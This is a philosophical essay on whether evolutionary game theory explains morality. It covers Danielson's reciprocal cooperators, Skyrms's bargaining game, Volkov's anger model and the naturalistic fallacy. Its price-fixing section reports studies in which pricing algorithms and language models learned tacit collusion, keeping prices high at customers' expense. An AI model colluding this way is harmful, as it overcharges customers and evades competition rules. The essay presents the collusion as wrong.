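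Danielson's basic game is a single Prisoner's Dilemma with no future rounds. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, explains that Danielson insisted on this because he regarded reciprocity in repeated games, like reciprocity among animals, as a mechanism of selfishness. Instead of giving the players future rounds, he let each examine the other's program before moving. He wrote the players in Prolog, a programming language based on logic.

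An unconditional cooperator always cooperates, and a straightforward maximizer in effect always defects against the other players here. The two more interesting players first run tests on the opponent:

- A conditional cooperator, based on Gauthier's constrained maximizer, checks whether the opponent would cooperate if it cooperated. If so it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.
- A reciprocal cooperator makes the same check and adds another, which is whether the opponent would defect if it defected. It cooperates only if the opponent passes both tests.

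An unconditional cooperator passes the first test and fails the second. It would cooperate whatever happened, so the reciprocal cooperator has nothing to lose by defecting against it. With the payoffs used above, the player on the left earns:

| | Unconditional cooperator | Straightforward maximizer | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
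| Straightforward maximizer | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The two conditional players differ only in the first column. If all four types are equally common, reciprocal cooperators average 2/3, conditional cooperators 7/12, straightforward maximizers 1/2 and unconditional cooperators 1/3.

Getting these players to cooperate with their own kind was harder than it looks from the table. If each program must work out what the other will do before deciding, neither may ever reach a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Danielson wrote approximations of both players that cooperate with copies of themselves. Philipps thought the problem for reciprocal cooperators went beyond programming, because neither can safely commit first when the other exploits anyone whose cooperation is already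 certain. He proposed that two players with the same rule cooperate by default if the rule doesn't determine what they should do, and noted that Danielson had already suggested something similar but narrower.

### A moral monster?

Philipps compares the two players to merchants. The conditional cooperator always sells at a fair price. The reciprocal cooperator charges a fair price to customers who bargain and overcharges everyone else. According to Philipps, Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". Danielson used the phrase, with a question mark, as a chapter title.

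Danielson defended the reciprocal cooperator on evolutionary grounds. Conditional cooperators help unconditional cooperators survive, which indirectly supports the straightforward maximizers who live off them. Reciprocal cooperators drive out both unconditional cooperators and straightforward maximizers. Philipps illustrates this with an example he credits to Gauthier, in which a farmer kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes.

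The payoffs in the table support only part of this defence. In a population without reciprocal cooperators, a straightforward maximizer earns 1/3 more than a conditional cooperator from each meeting with an unconditional cooperator, and 1/3 less from each meeting with a conditional one. Conditional cooperators therefore earn more than maximizers whenever they outnumber unconditional cooperators. They also earn more than unconditional cooperators as long as any maximizers remain. Under the replicator dynamics, conditional cooperators eventually outnumber unconditional ones, and the maximizers then die out while some unconditional cooperators survive.

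Danielson is right that once the exploiters have gone, unconditional cooperators may become more common by drift, as they can among tit-for-tat players, and a new exploiter could then prosper. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this by keeping the trusting players rare. In human terms, that means harming innocent people so that criminals will have nobody to rob. Philipps makes a harsher comparison, to a country that expels its asylum seekers to deprive neo-Nazis of a target. He concludes that the attempt to deduce morality from rationality fails once real people replace the rabbits.

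Philipps also doubts that the reciprocal cooperator is always the more rational player. Bargaining takes time, and he cites Max Weber's observation that American department stores did well by offering reliable prices without haggling, a practice Weber traced to religious and moral motives. Kuipers (2022), an artificial intelligence researcher, warns that if many people follow models in which the best choice is to exploit trusting partners, trust and cooperation decline throughout society. Danielson's later *Competition among cooperators* (2002) gives some support to this worry. He let reciprocal preferences evolve in simulations of several games, and in some of them hierarchies emerged as reciprocators exploited fellow cooperators. He found that reciprocity was necessary for the best cooperation but not sufficient.

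These losses would give a self-interested player a reason to spare trusting people only if that player bore them. Other players could make this happen by refusing to cooperate with anyone who exploits trusting people. Philipps shows that such a rule is possible. Gauthier's player responds to what the opponent will do, and Danielson's responds to the opponent's rule, so a further player could respond to Danielson's rule by defecting against it. But with the payoffs above, each refusal lowers the refusing player's payoff by 1/3, the difference between joint cooperation and joint defection. Protecting trusting people would itself be a sacrifice, and someone would have to explain how it benefits the player who makes it.

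Most people would share Gauthier's verdict on the reciprocal cooperator, but his argument for constraint does not support it. He argues for keeping agreements on the grounds that other people will cooperate only with those who keep them. Unconditional cooperators cooperate with everyone, so this gives no reason to treat them fairly. Gauthier's definition of a constrained maximizer does include fairness, and his player cooperates with them. In Danielson's game, though, that player gives up 1/3 in every such meeting and gains nothing in return. A player who accepts this loss may well deserve to be called moral, but it can't be doing so because the disposition is to its advantage.

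## Dividing a cake and what the model explains

People who cooperate usually have to decide how to share what they gain. The Prisoner's Dilemma leaves out this problem because its payoffs already fix what each player gets from cooperating. Gauthier made fairness a condition of the agreements his players keep. The American philosopher Brian Skyrms wanted to know where a rule of fair sharing might come from.

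In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), Skyrms imagines two people who find a chocolate cake to which neither has a better claim. Each writes down the share they want and hands the paper to a referee. If the shares add up to more than the whole cake, the referee eats it and they get nothing. Otherwise, both get what they asked for. When experimenters asked people to divide a dollar between themselves, everyone split it equally.

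Self-interest alone doesn't explain the equal split. A player who expects the other to claim two thirds does best to claim one third, and vice versa, so that pair of claims is an equilibrium, as is every other pair of positive claims that adds up to the whole cake. It doesn't help much to ask what people would choose if they didn't know which share would be theirs. If a coin toss will decide, someone who only wants as much cake as possible on average has no reason to prefer an equal split to a 99-to-1 split. The philosopher John Rawls reached the equal split by having people guard against the worst outcome, but Skyrms saw no reason for both players to be so pessimistic.

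Evolution narrows the options because players who use a common strategy mostly meet others who use it. If everyone demands 60 per cent, everyone gets nothing, and a newcomer who demands 30 per cent does better. If everyone demands 30 per cent, a newcomer can demand a little more and still get it. Half is the only demand that is evolutionarily stable when the whole population makes it.

### Two places a population can end up

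Skyrms's simplest version allows three demands. Modellers often call them modest, fair and greedy, names with the same drawback as "nice" and "forgiving". The player on the left gets:

| | Other demands 1/3 | Other demands 1/2 | Other demands 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Demand 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Demand 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a third of the population starts with each demand and players meet at random. Those who demand 1/3 always get it. Those who demand 1/2 succeed in two meetings out of three, so they also average 1/3. Those who demand 2/3 succeed in one meeting out of three and average 2/9. The population average is 8/27.

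The replicator dynamics multiply each demand's share of the population by its payoff divided by the average payoff. One generation raises the shares demanding 1/3 and half from 1/3 to 3/8 each, and lowers the share demanding 2/3 to 1/4. Demanding half is now safer and earns 3/8, while demanding 1/3 still earns 1/3. After another generation, about 38 per cent demand 1/3, 43 per cent demand half and 19 per cent demand 2/3, and from there the equal sharers take over.

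A population can also settle into an unequal pattern in which half demand 1/3 and half demand 2/3. The low demanders get 1/3 every time. The high demanders get 2/3 half the time and nothing otherwise, which also averages 1/3. A newcomer who demands 1/2 succeeds only against low demanders and averages 1/4, so equal sharing can't spread. If the high demanders exceed half the population, they meet each other more often and earn less than 1/3, which brings their numbers back down.

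Everyone in this mixed population earns the same on average, so anyone who calls it unjust must be objecting to the individual divisions. They all earn less than they would by sharing equally, because on average a third of each cake is wasted. When two high demanders meet, they get nothing, and when two low demanders meet, they leave a third of the cake unclaimed.

Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, let players divide ten dimes and ran the dynamics from 100,000 randomly chosen starting points. Equal division took over in 62,209 runs. In another 27,469, the population split between players demanding four dimes and players demanding six, and nearly all the rest ended in more unequal mixtures. When they varied how finely the good could be divided, equal division took over in 57 to 63 per cent of runs.

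Occasional mistakes or experiments can move a population out of an unequal mixture, but this may take a very long time. In the mixture of fours and sixes, a third of the players demand six, and demanding five becomes worthwhile only when that proportion falls below a fifth. Alexander and Skyrms point out that a population of 10,000 would need 1,334 of the players who demand six to try demanding five at the same time.

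Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, found another obstacle by adding a player who tosses a coin to decide between demanding 1/3 and demanding 2/3. Two such players average 1/3 against each other, while a newcomer who demands half averages 1/4 against them. A population of coin-tossers is therefore stable too. Barrett and colleagues say they can't tell whether it is more or less robust than equal sharing.

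### Who meets whom

Skyrms got a much stronger result by dropping the assumption that players meet at random. Let p be the share of the population that makes a certain demand. A player who makes that demand now meets another who makes it with probability

p + e(1 − p),

where e measures how strongly like tends to meet like. This helps equal sharers, who do well together, and hurts high demanders, who get nothing from each other.

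If e is 0.2, the mixed population settles at 62.5 per cent low demanders and 37.5 per cent high demanders, and both still average 1/3. A few newcomers who demand half will meet one another with probability 0.2 and low demanders with probability 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. They succeed 70 per cent of the time and average 0.35, so they can now spread. In general they average (e + 1/2)/2, which is more than 1/3 when e exceeds 1/6.

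D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, confirmed that the unequal mixture practically disappears when e is 0.2, but they asked why everyone should tend to meet their own kind. Only equal sharers gain from doing so, since low demanders get what they demand whoever they meet and high demanders do better avoiding each other. When they let only the equal sharers seek each other out, the unequal mixture came back. By the formula above, newcomers who demand half then average only 0.3. When high demanders also avoided one another, the range of starting points leading to the unequal mixture grew by about two thirds.

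Geography provides a less arbitrary reason for players with the same strategy to meet. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a square grid, where each played with eight neighbours and then copied the most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better than the player. Equal division took over in more than 99.5 per cent of runs, after about 16 generations on average. When they gave players new random neighbours every generation, the figure dropped to roughly 70 per cent, so the difference came from the fixed neighbourhoods, not the copying rule.

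In the ten-dime game, a patch of equal sharers, who each demand five dimes, grows at its edges. A player at the edge who demands six gets nothing from three equal sharers and can profit from at most five other neighbours, for a total of at most 30 dimes. In that arrangement, the adjoining equal sharers earn 35, and those surrounded by other equal sharers earn 40. Equal sharers at the edge therefore have no reason to switch to six, and players across the edge start to copy them.

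But societies also contain groups that people can recognise, and these can make unequal sharing efficient. Suppose members of one group demand 2/3 of the cake when they meet members of another, who demand 1/3. The whole cake is shared out, and nobody can gain by changing their demand alone. In *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, O'Connor (2022) reports that once modellers divide the population into social categories, fairness is no longer the expected outcome and discriminatory norms often emerge. Unlike in the mixed population above, one group ends up poorer from its dealings with the other. The same process of copying success can therefore produce either fair sharing or discrimination, depending on whether players can recognise each other's group.

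### What has the model explained?

Skyrms concluded that his results might be "a beginning of an explanation" of the origin of our concept of justice. But even if equal division always won, it would not be obvious that a concept had evolved, because the players make demands without having any opinions about what anyone deserves.

D'Arms (2000) raises this objection in *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?* He complains that evolutionary explanations of morality contain very little about what morality is. One plausible view ties morality to sanctions, such as punishment and guilt, and Skyrms's model doesn't fit that view. In a population of equal sharers, someone who demands 2/3 gets nothing, and this loss is enough to deter them, so guilt would be redundant if the model fully explained morality. Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*,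 quotes D'Arms's remark that "recognition of the lost returns should suffice" without any tendency to feel guilty.

Guilt may still have played a part in the evolution of fairness. Knowing that one needs food ought to be enough to make one eat, yet hunger evolved anyway. Guilt might similarly keep people from demanding too much when they haven't worked out the consequences. But the model doesn't support this hypothesis, because its players simply notice their losses and guilt isn't part of it.

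Kitcher (1999) makes a similar objection in *Games Social Animals Play*. Skyrms can explain why a greedy newcomer fails in a population of equal sharers, but not why the others would resent the newcomer, or distinguish someone who takes an unfair share from someone whose interests merely conflict with theirs. Kitcher thinks the model may account for behaviour that agrees with our sense of justice, but not for the "superstructure of concepts and principles" we use to judge it. So Skyrms has evidence for the claim about behaviour, but none yet for the claim about moral judgement.

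Kitcher was more worried whether anything like the game had happened in human prehistory. When two animals found a fruit tree, one was usually strong enough to take what it wanted. A referee powerful enough to enforce the rules could have taken the whole prize. He thought that bargaining between equals came only after alliances had restrained the strong, so a model of it starts too late. Skyrms (1999), in *Reply to critics*, answered that the bargaining game is quite generally significant for social exchange and matters at least as much as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The referee is perhaps easier to defend, since D'Arms and colleagues suggest that food might spoil while two people argue over it. The assumption that the players are equal is harder to defend, because it makes an equal split look like the obvious answer.

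J. McKenzie Alexander, who worked with Skyrms on the neighbourhood model, later modelled fairness, trust and punishment on many kinds of network in *The Structural Evolution of Morality* (2007). In the same book, he argued that every such model, including his own, can be read as describing only behaviour. A modeller can label a strategy "punish", but the results would be the same for people who only acted as if they were punishing wrongdoers. Alexander wrote that we want "an account of why people really punish".

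Volkov illustrates the point with people who begin each day by reciting rules, such as to penalise anyone who shares unequally, and to stop sharing if those who have stopped are doing better. They follow these rules because they expect to profit, and they have no feelings about fairness. An evolutionary model would describe them as well as it describes us.

The problem also arises with real people. Barrett and colleagues suggest that participants in cake-cutting experiments may demand half because they assume the other player thinks as they do and will make the same demand. Someone who assumes this will see that only a demand of half or less can succeed, and will ask for half. This reasoning doesn't involve justice, but it produces the behaviour Skyrms set out to explain.

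### Levy on learning from success

Levy, in *Game Theory, Indirect Modeling and the Origins of Morality*, asks whether the models explain anything about real societies, leaving aside what exactly they are meant to explain. He calls them indirect because the modeller studies an imaginary population and relies on its resemblance to the real one. Such work can progress either by understanding the imaginary population better or by adding causes that operate in the real world. Both involve making a simple model more detailed, so it is easy to mistake the first for the second. Levy thinks this happened when modellers moved from Skyrms's equations to players on a grid.

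Levy most doubted the assumption that people learn morality by copying whoever is doing well. Children learn much of it from parents and teachers, whether or not those adults are successful, and people of all ages tend to conform to what most others do. These ways of learning could produce quite different results. If everyone adopted the most common of the three demands, each demand would win from a third of random starting points, and demanding half would have no advantage. Levy knew of no study that had tested whether equal division survives these changes in how people learn, and doubted that it would.

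He also questions the symmetry of the game. Real rules of sharing often depend on who produced the good and who needs it most. In the game, the cake is a windfall and the players are interchangeable, so an explanation of their equal split may not extend to a harvest that one person grew and another needs to survive.

Levy's criticism of learning matters for the wider dispute as well as for the science. If children learn to share equally because their parents insist on it, the habit could persist among people who would earn more without it, and it wouldn't have developed through strategic cooperation.

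### Volkov's angry agents

Volkov replies mainly to D'Arms and Alexander, and defers the question of whether the models fit human prehistory. He accepts that earlier modellers didn't say what they meant by morality. His remedy is to choose a definition and then show that a computer model can represent it.

The definition comes from a family of views Volkov calls emotionism, on which moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions. On a simple version, to judge that cheating is wrong is to feel, or be disposed to feel, something like anger or guilt about it. Volkov admits this has counterexamples. People can condemn a wrong from twenty years ago without feeling anything, and can feel ashamed of tripping in front of someone they fancy, which isn't a moral matter. But he doesn't need the definition to be the best one. Alexander claimed that no adequate conception of morality could go into such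 a model, so one reasonable conception that can would be enough to refute the claim.

Volkov then separates three things that morality might involve: how people behave, what they feel, and what moves them to act. Behaviour can hide moral motives. For example, citizens whom a dictatorship forces to inform on their neighbours may feel terrible guilt and badly want to stop. A simulation can't reproduce feelings themselves, because no programmer can make an agent feel guilty, but Volkov thinks a model can represent motivation.

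He relies on psychologists who define emotions by what triggers them and what they incline people to do. Unfair treatment or a threat may trigger anger, which inclines people to correct the offender even if they lose something by it. Guilt follows one's own wrongdoing and inclines people to make sacrifices in the hope of winning back sympathy. On this definition, an emotion is a function that takes behaviour as input and makes certain behaviour more likely. It need not determine what a person does, since an angry person may still decide to walk away.

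To show that this can work, Volkov built a small model of anger. Each of 200 agents plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with its neighbours on a network. An agent gets 4 points for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating with a defector. Some agents are unemotional and play for these points alone. For the others, anger changes both the payoffs and the way they choose:

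- An emotional agent loses d points whenever another player defects against it.
- If it was cooperating at the time, it may punish the defector, and it does so more often the more vengeful it is. Punishing costs it c points, takes h points from the defector and gives it v points of satisfaction.
- Both types tend to copy strategies that do better in their neighbourhood, but an emotional agent takes up defection only if the gain is greater than d.

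Agents also change type, though less often. They compare the average payoffs of the emotional and unemotional agents around them and tend to switch to the type with the higher average. An exploited emotional cooperator who punishes ends up with 1 − d + v − c points, and the defector with 4 − h.

Volkov ran the model 100 times with each of two settings, for 10,000 rounds per run. In both, c was 0.5 and h was 2, so a defector who exploited an emotional cooperator and got punished earned 2 points, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. With v at 2 and d at 1, the population settled into a mix of emotional and unemotional cooperators. With v at 1.5 and d at 0.1, emotional defectors survived alongside emotional cooperators.

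The first population is more moral if judged by behaviour, but the second is more moral by Volkov's definition. Some of the first population's cooperators are unemotional and therefore amoral. The second population is completely moral even though some of its members defect, because all of them have the emotion that is supposed to make agents moral. "Moral" here is the opposite of "amoral", not of "wicked", so an emotional defector resembles a person who has a conscience and ignores it. Earlier modellers could not draw this distinction because they defined a moral agent as one with the right strategy.

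### Is anger just another parameter?

Volkov calls his model "woefully bad" as a serious account of anger, and says he has ignored how much the results depend on the settings. It would be unfair to reject his argument for using a crude simulation, but the way he keeps score is a more serious problem.

Volkov says that moral emotions are puzzling because they often lead people to act against their own interests. In his model, punishing reduces the exploited agent's material payoff from 1 point to 0.5. But he also adds the satisfaction of revenge and subtracts the distress of suffering a defection, which brings the punisher's total to 1.5 points with the first setting and 1.9 with the second. An unemotional cooperator in the same position gets only 1. These totals also decide which type spreads, so the satisfaction of revenge gives angry agents an evolutionary advantage, and punishing is no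 longer the sacrifice that needed explaining.

Anger might still bring material gains by making defection less attractive to nearby agents. To test this, a modeller would have to let emotions guide the agents' choices while only material gains decided which emotions spread. Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach. In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell applies it to a version of the cake game to ask whether people who dislike inequality can survive in competition with selfish ones. Their dislike would be a reason to demand half, and it would have to survive without a bonus for having it.

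Volkov replies directly to Alexander's complaint about labels. He says anyone can read his agents as following a script without emotion, but the anger mechanism then corresponds to nothing in the world. That isn't quite true, because parts of the model could also describe traffic wardens, who needn't be angry with anyone. The wardens would earn a commission of v for every fine, put in effort c to issue it, and lose d from their pay whenever someone parks illegally on their street. The driver would pay h.

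Wardens on commission do have a motive that other people lack, and two wardens can have the same motive while only one of them issues fines. Volkov has therefore shown that an evolutionary model can represent motivation separately from behaviour, which improves on Skyrms and answers part of Alexander's objection. He hasn't shown that the motivation in his model is anger, let alone moral anger. His agents react only when someone defects against them, so even if they are angry, they may just be bearing a personal grudge.

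Volkov expects richer models to make the unemotional reading less and less plausible. That seems right about anger. A warden loses interest in parked cars when the commission stops, but a person who has been cheated may want an admission or an apology long after there is any money to gain. An agent with enough of these tendencies would be hard to describe without mentioning anger. But its status as a moral agent would still depend on whether emotionism is true, which Volkov had to assume before he ran the simulation.

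## Price-fixing algorithms and the naturalistic fallacy

Two companies that sell similar goods are often in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting means undercutting the other. If they compete week after week, they may keep prices high without discussing it, because each expects a price cut to provoke another. Economists call this tacit collusion. It is reciprocal, can be stable, and counts as cooperation by game theory's definitions, but it makes customers pay more.

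Some writers conclude that reciprocity is right because it evolved. Price-fixing is a good test of that inference, because it has much of what made tit for tat successful, yet hardly anyone thinks it is right. Simple pricing programs make the test cleaner because they learn only from their profits, whereas human managers may also hold back from a price cut out of friendship or loyalty.

### How the programs learned

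In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two pricing programs in a simulated market to learn by trial and error. The programs started with no knowledge of the market, no way to communicate, and no instructions to collude.

Each program used Q-learning, a method that relies on a table of scores, with one entry for each price the program could charge in each situation. There were 15 possible prices. A situation was the pair of prices from the period before, so the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. Suppose a program charged price a in situation s, earned a profit of π and ended up in situation s′. It then replaced the old score, Q(s, a), with

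(1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(π + δM),

where M is the highest score in the table for situation s′. The number α sets how much weight new experience gets, and δ sets how much the next period's profits count compared with this period's. In the main experiments δ was 0.95. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually came to choose whichever price had the highest score. Their strategies usually took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle.

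Each item in this market costs 1 to make. If the sellers met only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47, which is the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both companies would charge about 1.93. If the sellers could choose only between these two prices, the market's demand formula would give the seller on the left these profits:

| | Other seller charges 1.93 | Other seller charges 1.47 |
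|---|---|---|
| Charge 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Charge 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The sellers' pricing game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging the high price counts as cooperating. Calvano and colleagues found that profits rose 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on how the pricing programs learned. In the version the researchers studied most closely, the figure was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 with three and 56 with four.

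High prices don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. The researchers therefore removed the programs' memory, which made retaliation impossible, and profits fell close to the competitive level. Profits also fell steeply when the programs gave little weight to the future.

The researchers also forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Where both had settled at 1.78, the other program lowered its price to about 1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the long-run profits of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

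None of the programs learned to retaliate forever. While they were still experimenting, one was bound to cut its price, and an unforgiving pair would then have been stuck with low prices for a long time. Generous tit for tat does better than strict tit for tat for much the same reason. In Axelrod's terms, these programs are both retaliatory and forgiving, and their forgiveness restores the high price.

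According to the demand formula, about 94 per cent of potential customers buy something at the competitive price, and about 73 per cent do at the monopoly price. On economists' usual measure of what customers gain from buying, they lose about 0.39 per period at the monopoly price. The two sellers together gain about 0.23 of this, and nobody gets the remaining 0.16. Reciprocity protects the sellers from each other because each can retaliate, but it doesn't protect customers, because a single customer can do little except not buy.

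### Language models as sellers

Few companies could wait hundreds of thousands of periods for a program to learn. Language models need no such training, and *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested them in the same kind of market. In each of 300 periods, a model received its production cost, recent prices and sales, and its own earlier notes. Its instructions made maximising the user's long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars.

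Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with each of two sets of instructions. One set included a warning not to undermine profitability, and the other included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales. GPT-4 charged more than the competitive price with both sets, and its profits came close to the monopoly level with the profitability warning. They report that their results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

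The models' notes offer a partial explanation. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the games, replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and reran the games from there. The models then set substantially higher prices, so the written plans did influence prices, whether or not the models felt anything like fear.

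Sellers can charge high prices without cooperating, as a small pilot with a newer model, GPT-6-Luna, illustrates. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports that three of five markets settled into collusion, with both sellers charging prices in a band around the monopoly price. When the same sellers continued, both stayed in the band for all 30 periods observed. When the researchers replaced one seller with a fresh copy, both were in the band in only 9 of 30 periods. Customers didn't benefit from the change, because the newcomers started near the maximum price they had been shown, which was above the monopoly price. The newcomers had no history with the other seller, so their high prices were not a reward for anyone's restraint.

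The arrangement is wrong because it harms customers, and the people who run or regulate the programs ought to end it, whether or not anyone blames the software. According to Calvano and colleagues, current competition policy typically targets explicit agreements, so collusion without one could escape it.

### The missing premise

The argument from evolution to morality is often no longer than this:

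1. Natural selection favoured reciprocity.
2. Therefore, people ought to reciprocate.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality pass from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how they got there. His objection is to the inference. The premise here is purely about the past and the conclusion is about what to do, so something has to connect them. The simplest connection makes the argument valid:

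1. Natural selection favoured reciprocity.
2. People ought to do what natural selection favoured.
3. Therefore, people ought to reciprocate.

The new premise is a moral claim, and it is hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of male lions, which kill unrelated cubs when they take over a pride. This tendency is probably an adaptation, but if humans had evolved a similar one, that would not justify killing stepchildren. Likewise, the fact that training favoured high prices in the pricing programs does not show that sellers ought to charge them.

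A more attractive premise is that people ought to do what sustains cooperation. If this means cooperation among those taking part, the sellers in the cartel ought to keep their prices high. If it means cooperation that benefits everyone affected, they ought to stop, but then the evolutionary premise no longer supports the conclusion, because such cooperation would be worth sustaining even if it had not evolved. Studying evolution might still help identify which kinds of cooperation people find easy, which is useful once they have decided what to aim for.

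### Moore's open question

A naturalist might close Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" with a definition. If "good" meant "helps to sustain cooperation", then showing that reciprocity sustains cooperation would show, without any further premise, that reciprocity is good.

The philosopher G. E. Moore objected to definitions of this kind in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Someone who knows that a practice sustains cooperation can still sensibly wonder whether it is good, whereas someone who knows that a man is a bachelor can't sensibly wonder whether he is married. Moore thought that this question stays open whatever natural property replaces cooperation, and concluded that goodness is not a natural property. The cartel's strategies, for example, sustain cooperation between the sellers, but most people who ask whether those strategies are good will answer no.

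Moore called the mistake of defining goodness in natural terms the naturalistic fallacy. People now use the name for Hume's is-ought problem too, but Curry's *Morality as Natural History* lists the two separately, along with the move from facts to values. They differ because Hume objected to a step in an argument, while Moore objected to a claim about what goodness is. Hume himself traced morality to human sentiments, but Moore would have rejected any definition of goodness in terms of them.

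### Binmore's equilibria

Ken Binmore, a contractarian rival of Gauthier, avoids both objections by claiming much less. In the lecture *The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007), he begins with the folk theorem, which applies to games that patient players repeat indefinitely while observing one another. Almost any outcome can be an equilibrium in such a game if each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on them, because a player who departs from the arrangement can expect retaliation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player can always secure 1 point per round by defecting, so any pattern of play that averages more than that for both players can last.

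A society therefore has many possible equilibria and needs some way to settle on one. Binmore thinks that fairness evolved to do this among foragers who had no leaders to decide for them. He compares fairness to the conventions of driving on the left in Japan and on the right in France. He points out that markets that open every day also have many equilibria. The cartel's high prices and the competitive price are two of them.

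This theory explains why people have rules of fairness without implying that they ought to follow them. Binmore writes that he has "no source of moral authority at all", and thinks nobody else does either. In his view, people who want a different society can try to bring it about simply because they want it. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (Binmore, 2006), he recommends fairness on purely practical grounds, as a tool that evolution has given us. Binmore does not try to derive an "ought", so Hume's objection doesn't apply, and he does not define goodness, so Moore's doesn't either.

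The game that matters to him is the one a whole society plays, so the players include the cartel's customers, as well as judges and police officers, who need incentives of their own to enforce the law. On this view, as Seabright (2006) summarises it, ethics can recommend only arrangements that enforce themselves. Competitive pricing meets this requirement, since no seller gains by being the only one to depart from it. A law against collusion can also meet it, if officials have reason to enforce the law.

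Whether the cartel is unfair is a harder question for Binmore. His rule for sharing between two parties, A and E, is

(x_A − s_A)/w_A = (x_E − s_E)/w_E.

Here x is what a party ends up with and s is what it has under the current arrangement, so x − s is its gain. The number w is the worth society assigns to the party, and a party with a higher w gets a larger share of the gains.

Suppose A is the two sellers together, E is their customers, and both have the same w. In money terms, the sellers get about 0.67 and the customers about 0.33 when prices are at the monopoly level. Returning to the competitive price would add 0.16 to the total, and the rule splits that gain equally, so the sellers should end up with about 0.75. Competition alone would give them only 0.45, so the customers would have to pay them about 0.30 per period to stop colluding.

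If prices are competitive to begin with, however, a cartel would make customers worse off than they already were, so Binmore's rule would never select it. The rule therefore compensates only cartels that already exist, and most people would call that compensation a ransom.

The measure of worth raises another problem, because Binmore predicts that a society's estimates of people's worth will shift over time until the fair division matches the one the parties would have reached by hard bargaining. If he is right, people might eventually come to regard a powerful cartel's profits as fair. He says openly that working norms of fairness balance power rather than replace it.

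The economist Robert Sugden agreed with much of this in a reply printed with Binmore's lecture, but doubted that ordinary fairness involves anything so elaborate. Drivers at a crossroads let whoever arrived first go first, without imagining a bargain. They expect others to follow the convention, and they resent anyone who breaks it because a breach harms those who comply. Sugden's account is probably closer than Binmore's to how people acquire many of their rules. Sellers might come to resent a price-cutter for the same reason, so feelings of unfairness can also support a cartel.

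To condemn the cartel, Binmore has to add that he and others would prefer the competitive equilibrium. That may well be true, and customers far outnumber sellers. In *Why do people cooperate?* (Binmore, 2006), he also gives reformers good practical advice, which is to design institutions on the assumption that knaves will find any loophole, just as tax authorities audit returns instead of trusting everyone to pay. But on his view, sellers who prefer high prices just have different preferences and are not making a mistake.

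### Curry's seven rules

Oliver Scott Curry makes the bolder claim that morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of cooperation. The solutions he discusses in his thesis include altruism towards kin, coordination for mutual advantage, reciprocity and ways of resolving conflicts. He combines this claim with Hume's moral psychology to argue that moral values are part of human nature and that evolution explains their origin.

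Curry later tested the theory with Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They searched ethnographies of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting others' property. They recorded whether people in each society regarded the behaviour as good or bad. People regarded it as good in 961 of 962 cases. The exception was in Chuuk, Micronesia, where people admired those who stole openly because it showed that they were not intimidated.

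This is strong evidence that people in very different societies value these kinds of cooperation, but weaker evidence that morality consists of nothing else. The researchers looked for cooperative behaviour and asked what people thought of it, so they could not have discovered how much of each moral code concerned other things, such as diet or sexual purity. Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists count purity as a separate foundation of morality. Curry disagrees, arguing that avoiding disease or contamination is not a problem of cooperation. But if rules don't count as moral unless they concern cooperation, no rule could be evidence against defining morality as cooperation.

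Curry's view avoids both objections if it is a theory of what people call moral, because it is then a claim about people's opinions. But such a theory can't establish that the cartel is wrong, any more than a survey could. If the view instead defines goodness as cooperation, it can imply that some things are wrong, but Moore's question applies again. We can ask whether the sellers' solution to their problem of cooperation is good, and the definition seems to give the wrong answer.

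Curry could reasonably reply that buying and selling is also cooperation, and that the cartel undermines it. But then two kinds of cooperation are in conflict, and his list doesn't rank them. Ranking them by total benefit would rule out the cartel, because the customers lose more than the sellers gain. But the principle that the larger total should win comes from utilitarianism, not from the definition of cooperation. Curry could instead say that cooperation within a group is good only if it doesn't exploit outsiders, but he would have to add that moral claim too. Plenty of the societies in the study would have rejected it when it came to their neighbours.

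### Kitcher and failures of altruism

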